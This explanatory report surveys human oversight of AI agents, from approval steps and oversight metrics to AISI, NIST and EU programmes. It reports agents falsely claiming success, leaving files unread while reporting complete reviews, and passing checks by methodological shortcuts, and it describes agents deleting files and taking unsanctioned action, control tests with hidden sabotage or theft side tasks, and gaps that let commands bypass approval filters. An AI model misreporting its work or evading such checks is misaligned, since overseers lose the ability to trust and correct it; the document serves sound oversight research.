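# Human monitoring and verification of AI agents' actions: the research programmes and what they measure

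## What overseeing an AI agent's actions involves

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools over many steps to carry out a task. A chatbot replies with text, but an agent built on the same model can also run commands, edit files, send messages and change database entries. Human oversight of an agent is the work people do to keep those actions within what they intended. They set limits in advance, allow or refuse particular steps, watch the work as it happens, and check and repair the results. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and companies that sell AI products commonly tell users to check the output. Whether people can oversee agents is an open research question, because an agent often acts faster than a person can follow and a long run produces more text than most people will read.

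### How a run proceeds

An action is one step by which an agent reads or changes something outside itself. Suppose a manager at a mail-order company gives an agent access to the customer database and types "Remove the outdated customer records." The run might go like this:

1. The agent's software sends the model the manager's instruction, together with a description of the available tools. Here there is one tool, which runs database commands.
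2. The model generates text containing a command, which looks up customers who have not ordered anything for five years.
3. The software runs that command on the database.
4. The database returns a list of 40 customers, and the software adds the list to the text that the model works from.
5. From this longer text the model generates its next command, which deletes the 40 records. The software runs it and the database returns a confirmation. The cycle continues until the model produces a closing message ("Deleted 40 outdated records") in place of a command.

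The trace of the run is a step-by-step record of the agent's actions, the results returned and any reasoning text the model wrote.

The manager never told the agent that "outdated" meant five years without an order. She may have had closed accounts in mind, and a few of the 40 customers may hold guarantees that are still valid. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describe such a user as delegating discretion along with the task, since she leaves the choice of procedure to the agent. Failures can occur when the model turns the goal into a plan and when the software carries the plan out. An overseer therefore has to check both that the command ran properly and that it was the right command, because the deletion could run without any error and still be a mistake.

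### Where a person can intervene

Before the run, the manager can define "outdated", ask for a written plan, or let the agent read the database but not delete from it. Passi and Singh call this steering, and their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows its drawbacks. The laboratory team was testing how well coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, handle ordinary research tasks, and its members disagreed about how detailed the instructions should be. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, so the agent had to work out the method itself and sometimes made wrong assumptions. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions, but the scientist had to work out much of the method first, and the project's supervisor worried that it would "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment,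 the agent did a little worse on the minimal prompt and cost more to run on the maximal one.

After the run starts, the manager can still step in before the deletion if the software includes an approval step, a point where the agent must wait for a person to allow, change or refuse an action. It fits naturally after the lookup, when she can read the list of 40 names. Without it, she has to watch the agent and interrupt it, and a database can delete 40 records in well under a second. Larger jobs may not give her much more time. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an allegation that Claude Code wiped a developer's files at that speed. At an even pace, someone who needed ten seconds to notice and press stop would have lost more than 4,600 files.

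After the run, the manager can read the trace, examine the database and restore records from a backup. This works only for reversible actions. The manager can restore a deleted customer record but can't take back an email that 40 customers have already read.

Most research on human oversight of AI concerns this last stage, according to Passi and Singh. In practice, people seem to oversee agents at more stages than this. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work and found that they set limits before a run, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the findings describe experienced users in well-resourced organisations, and less practised users may well do less to oversee their agents.

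### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means observing what an agent does, during or after a run. Verification means using evidence to establish that an action or its result meets a stated requirement.

Suppose the log of the run contains the line "deleted 40 records". A manager who reads the line has monitored the agent, and she knows what the software reported. The command may nevertheless have run on a test copy of the database, or the database may have reversed the deletion after a later error. To verify the deletion she queries the live database herself and searches for the 40 customer numbers. If none of them turns up, the records are gone. To find out whether they were the right records, she has to compare the backup with the company's rule on which customers to keep. (How far she can trust the log line by itself depends on how the log is built, and in particular on whether the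 agent could have written or altered it.)

In tests, agents' reports often don't match what they did. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for a run in which the agent reports completion but the state of the system shows otherwise. One of its two test sets was AppWorld, a collection of tasks in simulated personal apps, where a database records the true outcome. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, false success accounted for 75.8% of failures on AppWorld. Some agents had looked up information, changed nothing and then signalled that they were done. Other AI models judging these runs could hardly tell real successes from false ones. The best scored 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to take a long, complicated series of actions as a sign of success.

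A report can also be accurate about every step and wrong about the outcome. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged some code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." The user had wanted the changes in an existing pull request (a proposed code change that someone must accept before it enters a project). That pull request took its changes from a contributor's own copy of the project, but the agent had uploaded its work to the main copy, so the changes did not reach the pull request. Someone checking the pull request would have seen the error, but someone checking only the test results would not.

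Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents review tasks with a set of required files, and in 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file entirely unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either described the review as complete or did not mention the unread files. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), agents could supply 93.6% of the tested facts about the state of their task when questioned directly, but only 52.0% could be recovered from their accumulated reports. However, a supervisor who is unaware of a problem usually doesn't know what to ask.

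Verification can only be as good as the requirement being checked. Passi and Singh describe a laboratory task in which an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used one fly's track to represent all the others. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the final figures fell within the permitted margin and passed the automatic check. The team found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong." The run would have failed if the requirement had covered the method as well as the figures. Specifying exactly what an agent must or must not do is its own field of research.

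### Four measures of oversight

Researchers who test oversight often use four measures. In the examples below, the mail-order company's agent has made 500 deletions over a month, and a reviewer has looked at some of them.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | The share of bad actions put before a reviewer that the reviewer catches | The reviewer sees 20 wrong deletions and catches 15: 75% |
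| False alarm rate | The share of acceptable actions that a reviewer wrongly flags or refuses | The reviewer sees 380 correct deletions and flags 19: 5% |
| Coverage | The share of relevant actions that reach a log, a monitor or a reviewer at all | Of the 500 deletions, 400 reach the reviewer: 80% |
| Detection delay | The time between an action and its discovery by someone able to respond | The agent deletes a record at 9:00 on Monday and the database administrator finds out at 15:00 on Wednesday: 54 hours |

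Each figure is informative only alongside the others. A reviewer who flags every deletion has a detection rate of 100% but is useless, because the false alarm rate is also 100%. When most actions are fine, even a low false alarm rate can leave a reviewer's colleagues with too many false alarms to follow up. The reviewer in the table raises 34 flags, 15 right and 19 wrong, so more than half of the follow-up work goes on deletions that needed none.

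Coverage limits how many errors a reviewer can catch. If the 100 deletions that never reached the reviewer went wrong as often as the rest, they include another 5 bad ones. The company then made 25 wrong deletions and caught 15, or 60%, whereas a test of the reviewer alone would give 75%. Delay can make an error irreversible. If the company keeps backups for 48 hours, a wrong deletion discovered after 54 hours counts as detected, but the record is still lost.

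### What a reviewer needs

The "mere presence" of a person in an automated process does not amount to meaningful human involvement or intervention, according to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, quoted in Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026). Organisations often describe their oversight by pointing to such a person, known as a "human in the loop". The Committee was writing about automated decisions about people, where it wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form their own view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a UK government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

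The Committee's reasoning also applies to a database clean-up, though it did not have one in mind. A manager who sees only the message "40 outdated records found, delete?" cannot judge for herself which records are outdated. The Committee's recommendations, which include stronger data protection rules on automated decisions, do not bind the government. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry, reports that the deadline for a government response has passed without any commitments.

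Information is the easiest condition for designers to appear to meet, because they can show the user everything. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to produce a two-word answer, and the log ran to 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need half an hour to read it.

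Whether the reader recognises an error depends on her competence. Another task in the biology laboratory asked an agent to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher first checked a plot of the left and right front legs, which alternate when a fly walks. If the plot does not show them alternating, something has gone wrong. This check would miss another kind of error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot looks plausible, so it takes someone who knows both the flies and the software to suspect the error. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automated systems erodes this kind of skill, but theirs is a position paper that draws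 largely on studies of other forms of automation and AI.

Reviewers also need time, and agents tend to take it up with many small requests. Mitchell and colleagues point out that at each approval request, the user has to judge the step as an expert would while keeping track of the plan and what the agent has already done. Users who answer many such requests may stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed settled for efficient oversight over perfect oversight, for instance by treating passed tests as a guarantee that code was correct. This is often reasonable, since an agent whose every action needs review saves little work, but it fails in cases like the fruit fly averages, where the test passes and the method is wrong. Samir Passi is an author of all three works, so their agreement is weaker support than it would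 be from separate research groups. None of the three measures how often reviewers miss errors.

The last condition is the power to intervene. Users need this as well as the ability to tell that something is going wrong, because neither is enough alone. In the mail-order company, a clerk might notice that a customer with a valid guarantee is missing from the database, but have no authority to halt the agent or restore the backup. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations name in advance who can stop a run, withdraw an agent's access or demand that it repeat the work, and that they count this as part of the person's job. Otherwise the clerk may take the blame for a deletion she could not have prevented.

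## The research programmes and what each tries to measure

Two government bodies have set out at length what they want to know about overseeing AI systems in use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in November 2023, tests advanced AI models, runs its own experiments and awards research grants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops technical standards and measurement methods, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this for AI. Universities, charities and AI companies take part mostly by giving or receiving grants. So far these programmes have published more plans than measurements.

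### What agents are equipped to do

AISI has already measured the supply of tools for agents. An agent can act only through the tools its software offers, so counting them gives some idea of how much there is to oversee. *How are AI Agents used?*, AISI's 2026 collaboration with the Bank of England, counted 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is an open standard that lets a developer package a calendar, a web browser or a cryptocurrency wallet so that any compatible agent can use it. Developers post these packages, called MCP servers, on public platforms such as GitHub.

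They sorted the tools into three groups by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. NIST uses the same groups in its taxonomy, where action tools range from logging in to a website and executing code to making phone calls and moving a robot arm. In the mail-order company, looking up the inactive customers is perception and deleting them is action. The company's agent does both through a single tool that runs any database command. This shows a limit of the method, because an overseer can learn from a tool's group what an agent could do with it, but not whether the agent ever does it.

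Over 16 months, action tools rose from 24% to 65% of monthly downloads, mainly because of tools for operating a computer or a web browser. General-purpose tools that work in open settings such as the web grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 95% of general-purpose downloads included the ability to act. If that 95% also held at the end of the period, tools that can act in an open setting made up just under half of all downloads by then. This matters for oversight because a supervisor cannot list in advance everything a browser tool might do, as they could for a narrow calendar tool.

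Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the published tools and 90% of the downloads. Most action tools were for occupations rated in the middle of the range for how consequential they are. Finance was the exception, with more action tools for high-stakes jobs than the overall pattern would predict. The number of MCP servers able to make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later. Many of them are for cryptocurrency, where a payment may be impossible to reverse, in which case reviewing it afterwards does little.

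AI models also help write a growing share of the tools. The researchers detected AI assistance in 6% of the servers created in January 2025 and 55% of those created in January 2026. A company that reviews its agent's actions may therefore also have to review a tool that another agent helped build.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. A developer can download a tool and never run it, automated systems can download the same package many times, and a company's private tools do not appear in public repositories. About half of the action-tool downloads came from the United States, but AISI notes that its data are skewed towards Western users of one download service, the Python Package Index. The figures do not measure how many actions agents took, how many of those a person saw, or how many were mistakes. Measuring coverage and detection rates requires data from inside the organisations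 that run the agents.

### Real auditors in place of simulated ones

AISI asks for that sort of measurement in its 2025 *Our Research Agenda*, as part of its work on control. Control means methods that stop an AI model from doing serious harm even if its goals turn out to be wrong. Typical methods are limiting what the model can access and having other AI models monitor it.

Researchers test such methods with staged attacks. They build a close copy of the code and infrastructure that an AI developer uses and put an agent to work in it. The agent gets a legitimate main task and a harmful side task, which it tries to complete without the safeguards catching it. Researchers judge a safeguard to be weaker the more often the agent completes the side task unnoticed. AISI concentrates on four side tasks: stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), stealing secrets such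 as passwords, setting up an unauthorised deployment inside the company, and sabotaging safety research. It has released a preview of these test environments, called ControlArena.

In earlier research of this kind, a language model usually took the role of the human auditor. AISI says it would be "excited to see empirical research on real human auditors". It says it may itself study how their success depends on their existing skills, the time they spend on each trace, and the tools available.

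Using a language model in place of a human reviewer could distort results in either direction. A language model reads the 7,230-word log from the Magentic-One test in seconds and doesn't tire over many logs, so it may catch things that a tired person would miss. It may also miss things that would be caught by a specialist, like the biologist who knew that a walking fly's front legs should alternate. A study could settle this by giving the same traces, some with a planted side task, to reviewers with different skills and amounts of time. It would have to report false alarms as well as detections, since more time might simply lead people to flag more.

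Elsewhere in the agenda, AISI plans to test whether AI models can insert security holes into a developer's code without being caught by "current levels of human monitoring". It also wants tests of safeguards to measure their cost and the friction they cause for users. Experiments can easily omit friction, but people will probably switch off a safeguard that interrupts them every two minutes, even if it catches everything.

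Some bad actions may also be too rare to show up in a test. AISI is concerned about models that misbehave so rarely that evaluations with small samples miss them. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one run out of 1,000. The chance that 100 independent test runs contain no example is 0.999^100, or about 90%. Even a reviewer who read all 100 traces perfectly would most likely find no harmful action, and the company would learn little about how the agent behaves over a year of use.

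AISI links tests to real use through a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Its sketch of a safety case for an agent that must not leak sensitive data depends on three claims: the testers found the full extent of the model's ability to steal data, the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in testing, and the developer extrapolates cautiously from the test results. The second claim looks hardest to defend when the safeguard is a person. Study participants expect planted errors and watch for them, while an employee may go months without seeing one. Better data on human auditors would also help AISI because it runs its own agents. Its *Incident Report* concerns a cyber test in July 2026 in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

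### AISI's grants

AISI has run three grant schemes that touch on oversight, and the share of each that concerns people checking agents' actions is fairly small.

The Systemic AI Safety Grants were first announced at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024. AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* names the 20 winning projects, chosen from more than 300 applications. Each received up to £200,000, for a total of at most £4 million. The project closest to overseeing an agent's actions is "The Safety of Operating Systems AI Agents", led by the machine learning researcher Adel Bibi at the University of Oxford and described in the university's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*. An operating-system agent works through the same files, windows and programs as a person at a desk, so it can do almost anything its user account allows. The project's subtitle is "Formulations, Evaluations,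 and Certification", which means the team has to define safe behaviour for such an agent, test agents against the definition, and find a way to certify those that meet it. The first task may well be the hardest, given how much trouble the word "outdated" caused in the mail-order company.

Several of the other AISI grants address oversight indirectly. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham is developing ways to investigate AI safety incidents and learn from them. Newton's Tree, a health technology company, has a project on the use and oversight of language models in clinics. Another strand of the scheme covers how automation affects operators' skills, and could provide direct evidence on the loss of expertise that Mitchell and colleagues warn about. These are aims that AISI published at the start of the work.

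The Challenge Fund followed on 5 March 2025, with £5 million. The government's press release, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, lists human oversight as a priority, with funding for controls that let people "reliably monitor and intervene" while AI systems work autonomously. According to AISI's *Grants*, each project can receive between £50,000 and £200,000, enough for 25 to 100 projects. Recipients report against agreed milestones and are paid in arrears. Within three months AISI had received over a hundred applications and had replaced the lump sum at the end of a project with monthly instalments, because smaller organisations could not afford to wait.

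The Alignment Project is much larger. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, and human oversight is one part of it. The project began on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the press release *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By 20 February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, and *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers, so companies that sell agents or the computing power behind them are helping to fund research on keeping agents under control. Public backers include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, an Australian government department and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has its own programmes on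 checking AI systems, Safeguarded AI and Scaling Trust.

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which works out at an average of about £450,000 each.

AISI describes three of the 60 projects in some detail, and one bears directly on what a reviewer can see. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The system is also designed to track where information from the web came from and how far to trust it. An experiment with human readers would be needed to show whether people who read these exchanges catch more errors. The other two projects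 are less directly related to oversight. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget, and physicists at Stanford are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable.

A fourth grant, to the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, funds five researchers for two years to study test awareness, an AI model's ability to detect that it is being tested. The results will matter to anyone who measures oversight, because if an agent behaves better when it detects a test, the traces reviewers see in an experiment will contain fewer or different bad actions than traces from ordinary work.

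In February 2026 the government expected a second round of the Alignment Project to open that summer, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now calls a similar programme in 2026 "unlikely". AISI still expects to offer other academic grants. *The Alignment Project* reports that over £27 million has been awarded to more than 60 projects.

### NIST's catalogue of monitoring problems

NIST started by asking practitioners what was going wrong, and released the resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), as AI 800-4 on 9 March 2026. The report covers AI systems in general, with particular attention to the most advanced generative models, and discusses agents throughout. The researchers define monitoring broadly, as any kind of measurement once a system is at least partly in operation.

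The team held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and the third had 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. That makes 216 participants, though the report elsewhere gives a total of over 250. About 200 of the participants came from outside government. The team also reviewed 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025. It started with 23 and found the rest through their references and participants' suggestions.

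Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. To draft the categories, they also asked three language models to propose groupings from the papers' abstracts, then revised the result by hand and presented it to the largest workshop. This process produced six categories, which the examples in the table apply to the mail-order company's agent.

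| Category | NIST's question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Does the agent still select the right customers after a model update? |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Does its connection to the database fail at busy times? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Can the manager tell from its messages which records it is about to delete? |
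| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Can an outsider hide instructions in a customer record that the agent then follows? |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Do the deletions respect data protection law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | If many shops use such agents, do customers end up better or worse off? |

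The finding by Rao and colleagues most relevant to human oversight is that human factors may be underexplored. They infer this because human factors took up a larger share of what workshop participants said than of what the papers covered, and because the category produced the most distinct problems, with six, compared with five for functionality and one for security.

Both patterns are weak evidence of a gap, and the researchers say only that they "could signal" one. The workshop figures count statements, while the literature figures count papers with at least one relevant excerpt, so the two shares don't measure quite the same thing. Security appears to get little attention partly because the team moved many of its problems, such as incident and vulnerability reporting, into a separate list that applies to every category. The search may also have missed relevant work. Psychologists and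 engineers have studied for decades how people supervise automated machinery, and a search for papers on monitoring AI after deployment will not find most of that research. Rao and colleagues cite a similar concern from one of their sources, that useful research may exist but be "simply framed differently".

The human factors heading also covers more than oversight. Its six problems are mostly about what users do and want: feedback between people and AI systems, users' intentions, their behaviour, who they are, the neglect of usage data, and the effort of collecting feedback. The question of whether a reviewer notices a wrong deletion would fit there, but nobody at the workshops seems to have asked how often reviewers notice such errors.

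Several of the problems elsewhere in the report do bear on the measures of oversight:

- **Coverage.** Organisations that spread a system over many machines struggle to collect the logs in one place, and with several agents, communication delays can make it impossible to capture what all of them are doing at a given moment. Some employees use AI services through personal accounts, which their employer can't see at all.
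- **Detection rate.** To calculate one, researchers need to know which actions were really bad. Participants complained that they lacked reliable data of this kind, and one of the papers found that such labels often arrive late, cost too much or don't exist.
- **False alarms.** Participants wanted agreed thresholds for how far a system may depart from its normal behaviour before someone has to look. Without one, each organisation decides for itself how many alerts to put up with.
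- **Detection delay.** Nobody could say how often to check. "Does continuous really mean continuous?" asked one participant.

Rao and colleagues cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's warning that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring. Participants added that keeping a human in the loop raises costs, that long agent tasks are especially expensive to monitor, and that customers may not want to pay extra for monitoring. Logs can also contain personal data that a company may not share without consent, which limits what an outside reviewer can see.

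One open question is "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Participants also asked how to reduce the burden on end users and how to combine automated monitoring with human checks. If software filters the actions first, people have less to read, but they never see the actions it doesn't flag.

Rao and colleagues collected views and did not test any method of monitoring, so their report is useful mainly as a list of things for other people to investigate. At least one participant or paper raised each item, but an item's inclusion is little evidence of how common or serious the problem is. The workshops were not recorded, so the quotations come from notes and are close to verbatim at best. The literature was also about nine months old when the report came out, and AISI saw the number of payment servers multiply during that period. In its own summary, *New Report*, NIST invites comments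 while it works out how best to support people who monitor AI systems.

### From problems to standards

NIST's next steps concern agents specifically. In January 2026 CAISI issued a request for information on the security of AI agents, open to companies, researchers and the public until 9 March. The AI Agent Standards Initiative followed soon afterwards, with three aims set by NIST: leadership in international standards bodies, open-source agent protocols that the wider community develops and maintains, and research on agents' security and identity. A concept paper on identifying and authorising agents was open for comment until 2 April.

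CAISI then planned listening sessions, starting in April, on what keeps organisations from adopting AI, with a focus on agents. The law firm Pillsbury told its clients that the sessions would cover financial services, health care and education, and that participants had to apply by 20 March with relevant examples from their own work. The sessions may provide operational detail that public download counts lack, such as how often a bank's staff override an agent. But the application requirement will favour organisations that already use agents and are willing to discuss their problems with a government agency. NIST can learn from consultations which requirements organisations would accept, although finding out whether a required log or approval step helps people catch errors still takes an experiment.

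Standards can still make such experiments easier, because two companies that record actions in different formats can't readily compare detection rates. Participants in NIST's workshops gave other reasons for wanting standards. One request was for a common layer across providers, to make universal security and monitoring possible. One complaint was that a company can't easily build a general monitoring platform when metrics are calculated differently for every use case.

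### Software supervisors and other funders

Some funders support research on software that monitors AI agents. In October 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced awards of $10.9 million for research on safe AI. One of the projects, at Princeton University, aims to continuously monitor the actions of autonomous robots, including self-driving cars and home robots, and to intervene when necessary. A car can crash within a second or two, before a human supervisor could read a report and respond.

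The AI Safety Fund makes similar grants. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, received money to build monitors for scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. These "black box" monitors use only what an agent writes and does, without access to the model's internal workings. The Institute for Decentralized AI is working on oversight for networks of agents. Other grants in the round went to different subjects, such as detecting biological threats, so only part of the total was for oversight.

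When software does the monitoring, people still have to choose the threshold for raising an alert and deal with the alerts that follow. A monitor with the same error rates as the mail-order company's reviewer would also raise more false alarms than true ones, and it would do so over far more actions. Funders who want to know whether people remain in control would need to test the monitor and its human user together.

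Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, has supported the Alignment Project since its launch in July 2025. Mark Greaves, Schmidt Sciences' director for AI, spoke at the time of making AI behaviour "aligned with human values". That broad aim could be served both by monitoring what agents do and by changing how developers train them, and the Alignment Project funds both. This makes it hard to estimate how much anyone spends on human oversight of agents.

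### The programmes side by side

| Programme | Money and dates | What it sets out to find | Reported so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI tool study | Tools from November 2024 to February 2026 | What agents are equipped to do | Action tools rose from 24% to 65% of monthly downloads |
| AISI control research | Agenda from 2025 | Whether safeguards, including human auditors, catch subversion | Test environments and a sketch of a safety case |
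| AISI systemic safety grants | Up to £200,000 each; announced 2024 | Risks of AI in critical systems, including agents that operate computers | 20 projects selected |
| AISI Challenge Fund | £5 million; opened March 2025 | Several security questions, including how people can monitor and intervene | Over 100 applications in three months |
| AISI Alignment Project | £15 million in July 2025, now over £27 million | How to make AI act as intended and stay under human control | Over 60 projects funded |
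| NIST AI 800-4 | Workshops in 2025, report in March 2026 | Which problems practitioners meet in monitoring | Six categories and a list of problems |
| NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative | Early 2026 | What standards, protocols and security agents need | Calls for evidence and plans for listening sessions |
| NSF safe AI awards | $10.9 million; October 2023 | Includes whether software can supervise robots and intervene | Awards announced |
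| AI Safety Fund | Over $5 million | Includes monitors for scheming and oversight of many agents | 11 recipients announced |

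## Asking a person before the agent acts

In an approval step, the person decides before the action has any effect, so approval is most useful for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email. It works only if the software selects the right actions for approval and the person then refuses the right ones.

### The steps of an approval

In the mail-order company, an approval might go like this:

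1. The model generates a command that deletes 40 customer records. So far the command is only text, and the database has not changed.
2. The agent's software compares the command with the company's rules. One rule requires approval for deletions, so the software holds the command back. The earlier lookup matched no such rule and ran at once.
3. The manager sees a request, which might show the raw command, a one-sentence description or the list of 40 names.
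4. She allows the deletion, edits it or refuses it.
5. If she allows it, the software runs the command. If she refuses, the model receives the refusal and any reason she gave, and generates something else.
6. The software records the request, her answer and the time, so that someone can later establish who approved what.

Each step can fail. The rule may let a harmful command run without the manager's approval, the request may leave out the detail that makes the command harmful, or she may approve the request without reading it. The command may also change after she approves it but before the software runs it.

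### Deciding when to ask

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists four triggers for approval in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for organisations that use agents. The last column applies the triggers to the mail-order company.

| Trigger | IMDA's examples | Mail-order example |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes actions | Editing sensitive data; final decisions in health care or law | Changing a customer's bank details |
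| Irreversible actions | Permanently deleting data; sending messages; making payments | Emailing 40 customers |
| Unusual behaviour | Opening a database outside the agent's work; choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median | The clean-up agent opens the payroll database |
| Limits set by the user | Purchases above a chosen amount | The manager wants to see any deletion of more than ten records |

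A company can write rules for high-stakes and irreversible actions in advance, at least for narrow tools. Rules for unusual behaviour are harder to write because the software needs a record of what is normal. IMDA also advises refusing an action by default when no approver can be reached or no policy covers it, which is safe but can leave an agent idle overnight.

Coding agents vary widely in when they ask for permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents' default settings for reading and changing files with their built-in tools.

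| Coding agent | Files inside the project | Files outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before writing | Asks |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses writing |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Refuses |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks before writing | Refuses |

These settings don't cover what an agent does to files through the shell, a program that runs typed commands. Most of the six products check shell commands by comparing the text of each one with a list of patterns. Claude Code has about 150 patterns, OpenCode has ten, and Cursor has none by default. The text of a command is a poor guide to its effect. A pattern that catches `rm`, the usual command for deleting a file, does not catch a short Python script that deletes the same file.

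Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 77 of them, a contributing cause was that the rules for built-in tools didn't cover the shell. In 52, a contributing cause was a filter that checked the command's text and not its effect. When an action gets through one of these gaps, no approval request appears, so the reviewer has no chance to refuse it.

### What the person can answer

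OpenAI, Amazon and LangChain have each designed approval differently. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask the user to confirm an action, or return control to a person, who changes the details or adds missing information before the action runs. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets developers set a policy for each tool and lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject an action.

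OpenAI's tiers mainly determine how closely a person has to supervise, while the other two designs determine what that person can change. The difference matters when a request is mostly right. If the manager notices that three of the 40 customers hold valid guarantees, and she can only answer yes or no, she has to refuse the whole deletion and hope that the next attempt is better. If she can edit the request, she removes three names and approves the rest. Watching the agent can catch mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for, but it takes all her attention.

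IMDA recommends asking the reviewer for a yes or no on straightforward actions, such as opening a database, and letting her edit complex ones, such as a plan. For high-risk actions, an organisation can also require her to justify her decision in writing. This slows her down and leaves some evidence of her reasoning, but she can still give the same cursory justification every time.

IMDA wants approval requests to be short and clear, with helpful context such as a risk rating, and advises against showing people long logs. In one of its case studies, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy reads files without asking. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or command. CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. Before a database backup, for example, the user learns where the copy will go and that the original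 will stay unchanged. This should help people who can't read the command, but if the same model writes both the command and the explanation, it may make the same mistake in both.

A permanent approval is risky because a later command can look much like the approved one but do more. In Tencent's example, a user approves a command that downloads documentation, and a later command downloads the same documentation and then writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy's monitoring can require fresh approval for the later command, but only if it recognises that command as suspicious.

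### What Article 14 requires, and when

The human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems does not mean that a person must approve every action. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them. *Article 14* lists what the people overseeing such a system must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor its operation
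- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar

A stricter requirement applies when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face on a camera. Two people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. Some law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses are exempt.

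People can override a system through an approval step or a stop button, but a stop button is of little use against a deletion that takes less than a second. The mail-order company's database clean-up would probably not count as high-risk. Software that screens job applicants generally does, and IMDA describes a more demanding arrangement for it at X0PA, a recruitment software company. X0PA has a person decide at both shortlisting and final selection, and trains recruiters to recognise typical errors, such as an agent misreading an unusual career path.

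None of these requirements applies yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14:

- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in certain regulated products, or AI that is itself such a product.

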